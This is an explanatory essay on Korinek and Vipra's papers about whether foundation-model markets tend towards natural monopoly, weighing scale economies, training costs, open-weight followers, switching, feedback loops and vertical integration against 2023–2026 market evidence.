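# Korinek and Vipra on scaling, natural monopoly and market concentration in AI

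## What the papers claim and how the claim changed

Foundation models, such as those behind ChatGPT, are large AI models trained on broad data that firms can adapt to many tasks. Anton Korinek, a professor of economics at the University of Virginia and a visiting fellow at the Brookings Institution, has studied since 2023 how many firms will end up supplying them. His co-author, Jai Vipra, began the work as a fellow of the Centre for the Governance of AI and had moved to science and technology studies at Cornell University by late 2024. In short, they argue that the costs of building the best models favour a few suppliers, and perhaps only one.

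The stakes are larger than in most antitrust questions because the market could become so large. Vipra and Korinek write of the suppliers in *Market concentration implications of foundation models* (2023) that "in the limit, they may compete for the entire economy". If a model can do any cognitive task that a person can do, every industry becomes a customer, and the model's supplier takes part in all of them. They call this scenario speculative. *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) puts the market for generative AI at $3bn in 2023, in a world economy of $100tn. It also cites the economist Daron Acemoglu's estimate that generative AI would add only 0.07% a year to growth. Korinek and Vipra concede that if he is right, the structure of this market will hardly matter.

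The paper went through several versions between 2023 and 2025, and the market it describes also changed substantially in that time. The first version was a Brookings working paper in September 2023. The authors took a shortened draft, Korinek and Vipra's *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2024), to the April 2024 panel meeting of the journal *Economic Policy* in Brussels, then rewrote and retitled the paper. The Institute for New Economic Thinking issued the October 2024 version of *Concentrating Intelligence*, and the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) issued an updated text in November. *Economic Policy* published the final article, Korinek and Vipra's *Concentrating intelligence* (2025).

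### Why one firm can be cheaper than two

The argument starts from the costs of building and running a foundation model. The main fixed cost, which a firm pays once however much it sells, is pre-training, the first stage of training, which produces the model itself. Vipra and Korinek cite an estimate that training GPT-4, OpenAI's best model in 2023, cost over $100m. Fine-tuning, which adapts the finished model to a particular use, adds a much smaller fixed cost for each use. Marginal cost is the cost of one more unit of output, here one more answer from running the finished model (inference). When fixed cost is high and marginal cost is low, average cost (total cost divided by output) keeps falling as the firm sells more. Economists call this economies of scale.

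The papers contain no formal model, and the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that training a model costs $1bn, each unit of output costs another $1, and customers want 1bn units. One firm can supply them for $2bn, or $2 per unit, spending $1bn on training and $1bn on running the model. If two firms split the customers, they still spend $1bn between them on running their models, but each has to train its own, so the total rises to $3bn, or $3 per unit. A market is a natural monopoly when one firm can supply it at a lower total cost than two or more firms can.

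This definition concerns only costs, not how many firms are in the market. Ten labs can train ten near-identical models in a natural monopoly, paying ten times for something customers needed once. The condition also still holds in a bigger market. With demand of 100bn units in the same illustration, one firm spends $101bn and two firms spend $102bn between them. One firm is only about 1% cheaper, and customers might gladly pay that much to have a second seller.

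Vipra and Korinek acknowledge in a footnote that a single producer would be efficient in principle, because training several large models for the same tasks duplicates costs. In practice, that producer would gain substantial market power, and a monopolist tends to sell less at a higher price. The efficiency argument assumes that the models do the same tasks. If one lab's model is better at programming and another's is better at drafting contracts, the second training run adds some variety, and the argument overstates the waste.

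Korinek and Vipra argue that AI has economies of scope as well as economies of scale, meaning that one firm can serve several uses more cheaply than separate firms could. A lab can sell the same model for checking code, planning holidays and giving health advice, which spreads the cost of training over many industries. They therefore do not expect a separate natural monopoly in each industry, because the same few firms could supply them all.

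### When the threat of entry is enough

Baumol (1982), in *Contestable Markets*, presented a theory he had developed with John Panzar and Robert Willig, in which the threat of entry alone can keep a monopolist from charging high prices. This holds only under strict conditions. Entrants must suffer no disadvantage in technique or in how customers see their product, and any firm must be able to leave the market and recover whatever it spent on getting in, which means there can be no sunk costs. An outsider can then "hit and run" by entering when it sees a profit, undercutting the incumbent, and leaving without loss once prices fall.

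Suppose the $1bn in the illustration is a year's rent on equipment that a firm can return at any time. If the incumbent charges $2.40, an entrant can offer $2.30, take all the customers and return the equipment when the incumbent responds. The only price the incumbent can charge without being profitably undercut is $2, the average cost. At that price the monopolist earns no excess profit, and customers get the savings of single-firm production. Baumol offered this as a benchmark and said that real markets are rarely, if ever, perfectly contestable.

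Now suppose the $1bn pays for a training run and can't be recovered. Stiglitz (1987), in *Technological Change, Sunk Costs, and Competition*, assumed Bertrand competition after entry, meaning that sellers of close substitutes undercut each other until price reaches marginal cost, which is $1 in the illustration. A potential entrant foresees that it would earn nothing above its running costs and never recover the $1bn, so it stays out. The incumbent can then charge the full monopoly price. Stiglitz proved that any positive sunk cost below the monopoly profit, however small, gives the same result, because competition after entry would be so fierce.

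AI fits Stiglitz's assumptions better than Baumol's. A lab can resell its chips, much as an airline can resell an aircraft (Stiglitz's example of an investment that is not sunk). But it has used up the chip time, electricity and researchers' hours that went into a model, and few buyers will want the model if rivals overtake it within months. So when Vipra and Korinek ask regulators to keep the market "contestable", they mean a market that new firms can still enter, since they can hardly be using the word in Baumol's strict sense.

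### Three snapshots of the market

In September 2023 Korinek and Vipra described OpenAI as the clear leader because of GPT-4 and the commercial success of ChatGPT. Google's PaLM 2 came close in capability, and Anthropic, a lab founded by former OpenAI employees, was a third contender. Korinek and Vipra divided the market into two tiers. At the frontier, among the most capable models, talent and computing power were scarce, and a few dominant firms might be able to set prices. Behind the frontier, both were easier to get, and Meta and others were giving models away, so they expected intense competition there. They were responding to a Google engineer who had argued, in a memo leaked that May, that neither Google nor OpenAI had any lasting protection against open-source rivals.

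By the April 2024 draft, there were two leaders. On MMLU, a test of knowledge and problem solving across 57 subjects, GPT-4 scored 90.1 and Google DeepMind's Gemini Ultra scored 90.0. The next best model, from the French firm Mistral, scored 81.2. Korinek and Vipra kept the two tiers and doubted whether anyone else would soon reach the upper one. Their figures were from February and soon became outdated. The draft lists Anthropic sixth, with 78.5, but according to the November version, Anthropic briefly led another widely used ranking in March, before the panel met.

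The autumn versions describe a crowd. In October the authors counted 14 companies with models better than the original GPT-4, and in November 16.

| Version | The top of the market | The claim about concentration |
|---|---|---|
| Vipra and Korinek, September 2023 | OpenAI leads; competition is intense behind the frontier | Frontier models tend towards natural monopoly |
| Korinek and Vipra, draft for April 2024 | OpenAI and Google DeepMind are level (90.1 and 90.0 on MMLU); the next best scores 81.2 | Frontier models tend towards concentration |
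| Korinek and Vipra, November 2024 | 16 labs have passed the original GPT-4; the top four are close together | Concentration is a risk for the future |

### The evidence for fierce competition

The November paper relies mainly on the LMSYS leaderboard, which ranks language models by letting them compete. Two models answer the same request from a real user, a person picks the better answer, and the leaderboard turns many such votes into scores with the Elo system from chess. On 4 November 2024 OpenAI's best model stood at 1340, Google DeepMind's at 1303, xAI's at 1290 and Anthropic's at 1286. For a gap of Δ points, the chance that the higher-rated model wins a given comparison is

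P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−Δ/400))

OpenAI's 37-point lead over Google DeepMind gives its model a 55.3% chance of winning a head-to-head comparison, which is close to even. Its chance against fourth-placed Anthropic is 57.7%. The original GPT-4 had a score of 1186 by then, and the same formula gives the new OpenAI model about a 71% chance against it. Korinek and Vipra conclude that the leading models are close substitutes, as Bertrand competition requires.

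That conclusion holds more firmly for everyday use than for demanding work. The votes come from people judging answers to their own requests, and two models can do equally well on a letter or a summary but differ considerably on a long programming job. An average over all requests obscures such differences, though a leading lab would find customers willing to pay extra for better results on demanding work.

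The other evidence is the speed of updates and the fall in prices. Each of the top four models had been released or updated in the previous three months. OpenAI had issued seven updates since releasing GPT-4 in March 2023, several of them shortly after a rival took first place. In under 20 months it had made the model more than three times as fast, increased the amount of text it could process 16-fold and cut the price of a given amount of output by 92%.

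A falling price doesn't by itself show competition, since a monopolist whose costs fall will usually lower its price too. The margin between price and marginal cost is a better test. In the April draft, Korinek and Vipra give a price of $0.03 per 1,000 tokens (the small pieces of text that models process) for GPT-4. In the November paper, they give $0.01 for its successor, GPT-4o. In both versions they describe the price as close to OpenAI's estimated cost of inference. They describe the rivalry as close to Bertrand competition and mention signs that some prices were below cost. They rely on outside reports and estimates, since the labs did not publish their costs per answer.

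If the description is right, it is hard to reconcile with a stable market. In the illustration, two firms that both charge $1 cover their running costs but lose $1bn each. Such fierce competition doesn't rule out a natural monopoly in AI, because it may occur in one while investors are still paying for the duplicated training. xAI, which Elon Musk founded in March 2023, is a similar case. Its Grok-2 reached the top three within 17 months, which Korinek and Vipra take as a sign that anyone willing to spend enough can compete at the frontier. By Stiglitz's reasoning, a firm in xAI's position should have stayed out. Korinek and Vipra's explanation is that entrants accept poor returns now because they expect much better technology and much larger rewards later.

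Rivals had caught up with OpenAI in quality, but spending was still far less evenly spread than the leaderboard scores. OpenAI's own products took 39% of spending on generative AI in 2023, and Microsoft's products, which ran on OpenAI's models, took another 30%, for a combined 69% against Google's 7%. The spending figures are older than the scores, which date from November 2024, but Korinek and Vipra wrote that month that OpenAI still had a significant lead in users and revenue. They attributed this lead to OpenAI having been first.

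### What survived the revision

The cost argument stayed almost the same. Every version describes a large fixed cost, a low marginal cost and strong economies of scale and scope, and says the market could one day be the whole economy. The November paper shifts the emphasis to what might happen next, above all the market tipping towards one or a few firms and vertical integration with large technology companies.

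Korinek and Vipra no longer described a single lab with a secure technical lead, and they distinguished less sharply between a concentrated frontier and a competitive remainder of the market. The 16 labs had passed a fixed target, a model that OpenAI finished training in the summer of 2022, so their success does not clearly refute the 2023 paper. Vipra and Korinek had written that computing costs at that level were "not high enough to deter entry for long" and that the serious barrier would come with larger models. They had also allowed for a small number of leading producers, not just one, so even four labs at the frontier are roughly within their forecast. They did not foresee how little pricing power those few firms would have.

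Korinek and Vipra softened their claim about natural monopoly, but not consistently. In the 2023 abstract, they wrote that the most capable models "will have a tendency towards natural monopoly". The April abstract mentions only a tendency towards concentration, and the NBER abstract says that economies of scale and scope "may create" such a tendency in the future. Yet the body of the NBER paper still describes a growing force towards natural monopoly, and its conclusion still describes a strong tendency toward concentration. The published abstract brought back the old term, as "natural monopolies in the future". The claim had changed from a description of the market in 2023 to a forecast that holds only if the cost of staying at the frontier grows faster than the profits firms expect from being there. In November 2024, Korinek and Vipra wrote that it was unclear which would rise faster.

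## How rising training costs could leave room for fewer firms

Only some of a lab's costs push the market towards fewer firms, mainly the cost of pre-training, which a second firm has to duplicate in full. Fine-tuning costs less, and Korinek and Vipra attribute part of that cost to the wages of people who label data or rate the model's answers.

Fine-tuning also needs specialist data, but the customer often has it already. A hospital can adapt a general model with its own treatment records. Vipra and Korinek point out that the lab would have to pay for such records if it wanted to sell health care itself. The savings from serving many industries with one model are therefore largest when other firms supply the specialist data.

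Korinek and Vipra's claim that inference is cheap needs qualifying for 2026. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports from the company's stock-market filing that Anthropic took in $17bn that quarter and had operating expenses of $17.5bn. Anthropic blamed the loss mainly on compute bought under short-term commitments, which cost significantly more than its multi-year contracts. A lab that outgrows its contracts pays more for each extra answer, and its average cost may stop falling. Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, illustrate the general point with a ping-pong ball factory. Once it is full, a second firm may be able to build the next factory more cheaply than the first firm could. In AI, the capacity limit may last only until new data centres are built, and Anthropic has committed about $895bn, mostly to compute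 and infrastructure.

### Why compute, data and talent are hard to buy

Compute is the largest of the three main inputs. Vipra and Korinek cite a report that Microsoft spent $1.2bn on a supercomputer to train and run OpenAI's models. Even firms with enough money may not get compute quickly, because only a handful of companies make advanced chips and the equipment for producing them, and new capacity is expensive. Korinek and Vipra expected compute to remain a bottleneck, although high profits and government subsidies were drawing investment into chipmaking. Anthropic's experience points to another barrier, which is that cheaper compute comes with long contracts. A newcomer with little revenue would struggle to sign them and would have to pay the higher short-term price.

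Data was once nearly free, because labs collected text from the open web. Korinek and Vipra cite a forecast that high-quality public text would soon run out, and a finding that 79% of US news sites had blocked OpenAI's data-collecting software. Late entrants face a less open web than OpenAI did, while Google and Meta have large stores of their own data. Labs can also generate synthetic data with existing models, but that takes more compute, so a data shortage partly becomes a compute cost. Goldstein and Salib argue that human text matters less since labs turned to reinforcement learning, in which a model trains on problems with checkable answers. Engineers have to build the training environments, which shifts some of the cost from data to staff.

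Skilled staff are scarce because learning to build frontier models takes years. They also prefer employers with plenty of compute and strong colleagues, so an entrant often has to pay a premium to hire them from a leading lab. Leading labs have good reason to outbid entrants, because the same efficiency gain saves more money on a larger training bill. To use invented figures, an engineer who makes training 10% more efficient saves $1m on a $10m compute bill and $100m on a $1bn one. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, estimated in 2024 that research staff made up 29–49% of the cost of developing a frontier model, and hardware made up 47–67%.

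### Scaling laws and the trillion-dollar model

Labs have been willing to pay these costs partly because they can predict what more compute will buy. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues found that a language model's prediction error, L, falls smoothly as training compute, C, rises:

L ∝ C^(−0.05)

Training a language model with ten times as much compute cuts its prediction error by about 11%, and cutting it by another 11% takes another tenfold increase. Researchers call such patterns scaling laws. A lab can train several small models, fit a curve to the results and estimate how well a much larger model will predict text before paying for it. Korinek and Vipra say this makes the investment less uncertain. The lab can't use the curve to forecast revenue, however, and they say continued growth in spending depends on economic benefits rising too.

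Korinek and Vipra report that the compute used to train frontier models grew 4.1-fold a year over 15 years. They cite Ben Cottier's estimate that spending grew 3.09-fold a year. Together, these figures imply that a unit of compute became about a quarter cheaper each year.

Korinek and Vipra remark that, by simple extrapolation, models could cost a trillion dollars by the end of the decade. The result depends heavily on the starting figure. Their April 2024 draft put the cost of Google DeepMind's Gemini at $630m, including staff, while the November paper gives $130m for compute alone. The table applies 3.09-fold growth to both figures.

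| Estimated cost of Gemini, late 2023 | Late 2029 | Late 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| $630m, staff included | $548bn | $1.7tn |
| $130m, compute only | $113bn | $350bn |

The trillion-dollar model would arrive in 2030 using the draft's figure and in late 2031 using the final paper's, but Korinek and Vipra kept the remark.

Actual training costs have grown more slowly. The most expensive run known by July 2026 cost hundreds of millions of dollars, about ten times as much as GPT-4's, according to Poleg's chart of Epoch AI's estimates in *The price of the frontier*. If costs had grown 3.09-fold a year since GPT-4's release, they would have risen about 40-fold. Labs publish little about their costs, so the estimates may miss some expensive runs, but a trillion-dollar model would cost more than a thousand times as much as the most expensive known run. In May 2026, Epoch AI found that the whole world's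 annual capital spending on AI was approaching $1tn, about the cost of that one model.

But the final run is only a small part of what a new model costs. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that OpenAI spent about $5bn on research and development compute in 2024, with just under 10% going to the final training runs of released models. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data, basic research and unreleased models. Korinek and Vipra note that the usual estimates omit trial runs, but their own extrapolation omits them too. A firm that wants to stay at the frontier has to fund the whole programme, and the cost of that programme has grown much faster than the cost of the largest run. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, total compute spending, including inference, was growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold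 at OpenAI in late 2026.

### How many firms the market can pay for

Korinek and Vipra's central argument is that as the investment needed for a frontier model grows, a market of a given size can support fewer firms. They suggest this realisation played an important part in the 2024 takeovers of the AI start-ups Inflection, Adept and Character.ai. But better models can do more work, which enlarges the market, and they don't say which effect will be larger.

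They give no formula, but a standard model of competition, named after the economist Antoine Augustin Cournot, can illustrate the argument. Suppose that customers spend a fixed total, S, each year, and that n identical firms each choose how much to sell. Each firm has revenue of S/n. In this version of the model, a share 1/n of the price is left over after running costs, so each firm has S/n² to pay its annual fixed cost, F. Firms enter until that sum only just covers F, which gives

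n = √(S/F)

If total market revenue S is $100bn and each firm's fixed cost F is $1bn, the market supports ten firms. Each has revenue of $10bn and keeps a tenth of it to pay the fixed cost. If S then doubles every year while F grows 3.09-fold, only about five firms can cover their costs after three years. If S and F grow at the same rate, the number stays at ten however expensive the models become. Because each new firm also pushes down the price, the number of firms rises only with the square root of S, so a market four times as large supports twice as many firms if F is unchanged.

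The number of firms depends heavily on what F includes. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) cites an estimate of $175bn a year for all generative AI revenue in June 2026. If a firm needs only a $1bn training run each year, the formula gives 13 firms. If it needs $25bn, the formula gives between two and three. The $25bn is half of the roughly $50bn that OpenAI has committed to compute for 2026, according to Epoch AI. The one-half is a guess, but a better estimate would still leave a large gap between the two results.

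So far, revenue has roughly kept up with costs. By You and Bye's count, the combined annual revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic tripled in 2024, more than quadrupled in 2025, and rose from $30bn to $105bn in the first eight months of 2026. Under the formula, the number of firms should therefore have stayed about the same, and it has. According to Epoch AI, the five labs with the most compute in late 2025 were Meta and the four that led the November 2024 leaderboard.

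That balance could change quickly if revenue growth slows, because labs have made spending commitments years in advance. Anthropic's revenue grew by 47% in the third quarter of 2026, after 144% in the second. Growth of 47% a quarter would still more than quadruple revenue in a year, but the slowdown matters for a firm with $895bn of commitments.

### Why a bigger market may not hold more firms

In the Cournot model, even the ten firms in the example charge enough above running costs to pay for training. Under the Bertrand competition that Korinek and Vipra described in 2024, even two firms with identical models could not charge enough to cover training, so a market of any size has room for only one firm. The price war that they took as a sign of healthy competition could therefore cause concentration once investors stop funding the losses.

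The accounts for 2026 suggest that competition is less extreme than that. Nolan reports that Anthropic made an operating profit of $974m in the second quarter and a loss of $567m in the third. Those results include research and training costs as well as inference, so customers were paying well above the running cost of the models. Competition still hurt Anthropic, as price cuts on new models and contractual discounts took about $600m off the third quarter's revenue growth. OpenAI was further from covering its costs in 2025, with revenue of $13bn against costs of $34bn, according to leaked accounts described in Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*.

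John Sutton, an economist at the London School of Economics, gave a deeper reason why growth may not bring in more firms. In *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991), he distinguished two kinds of sunk cost. Technology determines some, such as the cost of the smallest efficient plant. Firms choose others, such as advertising and research, to make customers prefer their product, and Sutton called these endogenous. A bigger market supports more plants if F is the price of a plant, but if F is a research budget, a bigger market makes it worth spending more to win customers, so the leading firms raise F, leaving no room for more firms. If competition leads each firm to spend 1% of the whole market's revenue on research, the Cournot formula gives ten firms at any market size, compared with about three if each spends 10%.

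Sutton tested the idea on 20 food and drink industries in six countries. In industries with little advertising, such as salt and sugar, larger markets could be much less concentrated, but in industries with heavy advertising, concentration stayed high even in the largest countries.

Foundation models seem to be a strong case of this mechanism. Scaling laws help labs estimate how much extra spending will improve a model, and a lab can sell a better general model in every industry at once. Korinek and Vipra compare how fast costs and expected profits grow. On Sutton's reasoning the two are linked, because labs spend more when they expect a larger market. If so, growth can't be relied on to keep the market open. But Sutton's theory sets a lower limit on concentration and doesn't predict that only one firm will remain. The limit also falls if labs specialise, because extra spending then wins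 fewer customers from rivals.

### Whether followers can compete cheaply

Goldstein and Salib, a philosopher and a law professor, reject the natural-monopoly reading. They argue that training costs are too small relative to the market to keep rivals out, if GPT-5 cost $1bn to train and OpenAI's 2025 revenue was over $13bn. They also argue that a firm can avoid most of the cost by staying a few months behind. Less than two years after GPT-4 was trained for over $100m, the Chinese lab DeepSeek reported training V3, a much better model, for just over $5m. Goldstein and Salib cite an estimate that the cost of reaching a given level of performance halves every eight months. Scaling laws also help followers, since on Kaplan's curve a model trained with a tenth of the leader's compute has an error only about 12% higher.

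The economist Kip Viscusi and his colleagues make a similar point about natural monopolies in general. In a textbook quoted by Goldstein and Salib, they call permanent natural monopoly "probably a rare category", because new technology changes costs. Lorries, for instance, eroded the railways' cost advantage.

The comparison with revenue understates fixed costs because it counts only final training runs. If OpenAI's other research costs nine times as much as those runs, as it did in 2024, the fixed cost is closer to $10bn than to $1bn. Goldstein and Salib acknowledge that DeepSeek's $5m figure also leaves out other research, but reply that others can now copy the method without repeating that work. If followers do avoid that research, final runs should take a larger share of their research compute. Denain and Wu found a share of 23% at the Chinese firm MiniMax but only 12% at its competitor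 Z.ai, and call the evidence inconclusive.

The performance of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, gives stronger support. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) counted the days from when a proprietary model first reached each open model's score to when the open model's weights became public. The lag was 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 and, in November 2026, 64 for Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese lab Moonshot. Amazon's Ergo was 175 days behind in December. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months since January 2026 on its own index. The gap may be wider in practice. *How far behind are open models?*, an earlier analysis of 17 benchmarks, put it at 4–6 months on public tests but 8–10 months on private ones, which developers can't train for as easily.

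OpenAI cut the prices of two of its latest models after companies moved some tasks to cheaper Chinese ones, according to TNW's *Anthropic’s revenue passed OpenAI’s for the first time last quarter*. A four-month lead can still be worth a great deal. At its third-quarter pace, Anthropic takes in about $23bn in four months, many times the cost of the most expensive known training run, though its total spending over that period is slightly higher than its revenue. Followers also earn far less than you would expect from their models' scores. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI firms together earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. Fast followers limit what the leaders can charge for older abilities, but they haven't yet taken over the market for new ones.

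### What became of xAI

Korinek and Vipra's best evidence that the frontier was contestable was that xAI reached the top three in 17 months. But few people can spend as much as Elon Musk, and xAI's high rank doesn't show that it could have left the market without loss, which Baumol's theory requires for a market to be contestable.

By 2026 xAI was still near the frontier but no longer a clear leader. Goldstein and Salib list OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind "and maybe xAI" at the leading edge, and Epoch AI ranks xAI as probably fifth in compute at the end of 2025. You and Bye put its annualized revenue at less than $1bn before SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, acquired it. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $1bn at the start of 2025 to a reported $65bn by the end of July 2026, and the company overtook OpenAI. Anthropic had been at the frontier since before xAI existed, so its rise is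 better evidence that an established lab can overtake the leader than that a newcomer can reach the frontier.

xAI did find a way to recover some of its spending. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent the whole of its Colossus 1 data centre and part of Colossus 2 for up to $15bn a year, according to Clawdbytes (2026), in a summary of an analysis by Epoch AI. The chips were therefore not a sunk cost, unlike the money that xAI had spent on training Grok. An entrant risks less than its total budget suggests, as long as compute stays scarce. In a glut, the data centres would lose much of their resale value too.

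## How the market could tip and how vertical integration could close it

Korinek and Vipra saw little reason to worry about concentration if competition stayed as fierce as it was in 2024. They described two ways that competition might end. One is market tipping, in which increasing returns shift a market from many competing firms to one or a few dominant ones. The other is vertical integration, which joins different stages of production, such as chips, models and applications, within one firm or through exclusive contracts.

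### The pattern that digital platforms followed

Korinek and Vipra base their account of tipping on digital platforms in the early 2000s. A first mover opened a market, rivals rushed in, and the firms often competed for years at a loss. Eventually most firms could no longer sustain the losses and dropped out, and the few survivors began to earn monopoly profits. Korinek and Vipra argue that the prospect of those profits had drawn the entrants in, since each hoped to tip the market in its own favor.

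You would therefore expect heavy losses and falling prices before a market tips, but a market that stays competitive can also show both for years. It matters more whether the forces that tipped platform markets also operate in AI. Korinek and Vipra list four: economies of scale and scope, network effects, data feedback loops and user inertia. They consider the first about as strong in AI as it was for platforms, although the cost of frontier models and the market for them are both growing much faster.

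Network effects, which make a product more valuable to each user as others join, are much weaker. A social network is useless without other people on it, but a ChatGPT user gains almost nothing when a stranger signs up. Vipra and Korinek gave only modest examples in 2023, such as prompting tutorials, which are more likely to cover the most popular model. The effects could grow if chatbots become places where other firms sell their services, because users attract developers, whose add-ons attract more users. By November 2024 users had created more than 100,000 custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT adapted to particular uses, some of which connected it to outside services such as travel planning.

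### Why more data may not protect the leader

In a data feedback loop, the developer of a popular model collects more conversations and uses them to improve the model, which attracts more users. Korinek and Vipra think this loop matters in AI but is not the main source of better quality. *Contested Ground* (2025), a paper from the consultancy Charles River Associates, finds that strong data feedback loops seem to be largely absent so far.

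Even a working data feedback loop may not favour the leader. Korinek and Vipra cite the economist Joshua Gans, who showed that learning from data can help the firm that is behind if the returns to extra data fall fast enough. Suppose, as an invented example, that a model trained on D million conversations has a quality score of 100 × D/(D + 10). A leader with 90m conversations scores 90, and a follower with 10m scores 50. If both double their data, the leader collects nine times as much new data as the follower but gains only about 5 points, while the follower gains about 17, so the gap shrinks from 40 points to 28. If quality rose in proportion to data, the gap would double.

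Oxera's *Is knowledge power?* adds that a leader gains no lasting advantage from data that quickly go out of date. Data keep their value longer when a product has to handle many rare cases. That may matter more as labs sell agents for long, unusual tasks, because a newcomer can't easily obtain a record of how such tasks go wrong.

Gans's result is also less encouraging for firms that have no data yet. Gans (2024) concludes in *Market Power in Artificial Intelligence* that the persistence of market power will depend on whether firms can trade data. In the example, the follower can catch up from 10m conversations, but a newcomer first has to buy or generate some data.

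### How easily customers move

User inertia keeps customers with a supplier even after a better or cheaper one appears. Korinek and Vipra consider it a strong force in AI, as it was for platforms. Flat subscription fees add to it, because customers pay full price for a second subscription even if they rarely use it.

Business customers seem reluctant to switch providers. According to *The Multi-Lab Enterprise* (2026), only 11% of enterprise teams changed provider in a year, while 66% upgraded to a newer model from a provider they already used. Yet the same paper's figures show that Anthropic overtook OpenAI in business spending on language models between 2023 and 2025. OpenAI's share fell from 50% to 27%, while Anthropic's rose from 12% to 40% and Google's from 7% to 21%.

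Rapid growth can explain both findings. OpenAI could have kept every dollar of its 2023 sales and still seen its share drop to 27% if total spending had grown 1.85-fold. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that business spending on direct access to models grew 2.4-fold in half a year, from $3.5bn at the start of 2025 to $8.4bn by the middle. Inertia helps a lab keep its existing customers, but it can't secure the lead while most spending is new. If growth slowed, the leader would be much harder to overtake.

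Demirer and colleagues also found that the share of firms using more than one model in a given month rose from about 25% in mid-2023 to 50% in mid-2025, but most of those firms still put over 90% of their use on a single model. The researchers take this as a sign of experimentation. The figures are a poor measure of how many firms use rival labs, because the firm-level records come from Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, which did not yet sell Anthropic's models. A company that bought GPT-4 there and Claude from Amazon would seem to use one model, while a company with two OpenAI models would count as using several.

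The same study found that no model led in every use, and that new versions of Anthropic's Sonnet mostly took customers from older versions. Open-weight models cost about 90% less than closed ones of similar measured ability, but they handled less than 30% of the traffic on OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to models. Customers evidently see differences between models that the benchmarks don't measure. These differences give labs some power over prices but also leave room for more than one lab.

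Business spending has become concentrated on three suppliers but has not tipped to one. The combined share of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google rose from 69% in 2023 to 88% in 2025, while the largest single share fell from 50% to 40%.

### The intelligence feedback loop

Korinek and Vipra describe a feedback loop that the platforms did not have. A lab with a better model than its rivals can use it internally to write code and, increasingly, to do research, so its staff finish the next model sooner. They can then use that even better model to build the one after it. In 2024 they cited Google's announcement that AI was generating more than 25% of the company's new code. If a model could eventually improve itself without human help, they expect that the leader could pull far enough ahead to become a monopoly.

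They attach a condition, which is that further progress must not become harder too fast. They give no formula, but this one illustrates the condition:

g = k × A^(s − d)

Here A is the quality of a lab's best model and g is its yearly rate of improvement. The exponent s measures how strongly better models speed up research, d measures how quickly progress becomes harder, and k is a constant. Suppose the leader's model is twice as good as the follower's, which improves by 50% a year. If s is 0.5 larger than d, the leader's model improves by 71%, and after a year it is 2.3 times as good as the follower's. If s is 0.5 smaller than d, the leader's model improves by only 35%, and after a year it is only 1.8 times as good, even if the leader's AI speeds up its research a great deal.

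Two other things weaken the loop. Rivals can often subscribe to the leader's released models, so the leader's advantage comes mainly from models it keeps to itself. Faster coding also speeds up only part of the work. If coding takes up half of a research project's time, a model that coded instantly would only double the project's speed, because the team would still have to wait for experiments.

By late 2026 AI was writing most of the code at the leading labs. If that had set off a strong feedback loop, the leader's margin should be widening, but there is little sign of it. According to the OECD's June 2026 policy brief, *Artificial Intelligence markets*, the number of developers whose models offer the best performance at a given price rose from two to eight in three years, and a developer typically stayed in that group for only a few months. A cheap, fairly weak model can qualify, so the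 count is weaker evidence about the most capable models. But open-weight models were only about four months behind the best proprietary ones in 2026, and Anthropic had overtaken OpenAI in revenue. These comparisons leave out unreleased models, where a widening lead would appear first.

### What firms gain by joining up

A lab integrates upstream when it joins with a supplier of chips, cloud computing or data. Google DeepMind uses chips designed by Google, and Nvidia, the leading chip designer, offers its own models. Google trains its models on data from YouTube, and Meta on data from Facebook and Instagram. Companies that hold such data often stop other labs from collecting it.

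Downstream integration joins a lab with the products that people use. In 2023 Microsoft charged $30 per user per month for an AI assistant in its office software, and Google planned to charge the same. Vipra and Korinek saw the matching prices as a possible sign of an emerging duopoly. They also likened adding AI to office software to Microsoft's bundling of the Internet Explorer browser with Windows 95.

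Integration can lower prices by removing a double markup. In an invented example, a chip supplier and a lab are both monopolists, each unit of AI service costs $20 to produce, and customers buy 100 − P units at a price of P dollars. The supplier charges the lab $60 per unit, and the lab charges customers $80 and sells 20 units. A single firm that owned both would charge $60 and sell 40 units. Its profit would be $1,600, compared with $1,200 for the two separate firms combined, so customers and owners would both gain. This benefit disappears if labs compete so hard that they sell at cost, because then only the supplier adds a markup.

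Integration also reduces hold-up. When a firm builds a data centre around one lab's needs, the lab may demand better terms once the money is spent, a conflict that common ownership removes.

An integrated firm can harm competition by cutting rivals off from an input or from customers. Even early access can give firms a head start on their competitors, as it did for Duolingo, Stripe and Morgan Stanley when OpenAI let them use GPT-4 before its release. The OECD warns that selective access to the most capable models could similarly favour large firms in cloud computing, cybersecurity and finance.

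### How Microsoft's hold on OpenAI loosened

Microsoft had invested close to $14bn in OpenAI by late 2024 and was its exclusive cloud provider. Korinek and Vipra noted that Microsoft was also developing competing models, and feared it could use the cloud contract to "strangle OpenAI".

Instead, Microsoft's contract with OpenAI became less restrictive. OpenAI already had deals with Amazon's and Google's cloud businesses when it renegotiated with Microsoft in April 2026 (Foley, *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again*, 2026). OpenAI's products still normally appear first on Azure, but OpenAI can now sell them through any cloud. Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's technology lasts until 2032 but is no longer exclusive, and Microsoft receives a capped share of OpenAI's revenue until 2030 (The Next Web, *Microsoft drops its exclusive licence to OpenAI's technology*). In October OpenAI extended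 its models to Google Cloud, which put them on all three major US clouds (Slashdot, *OpenAI Models Are Now On All Three Major US Cloud Platforms*, 2026).

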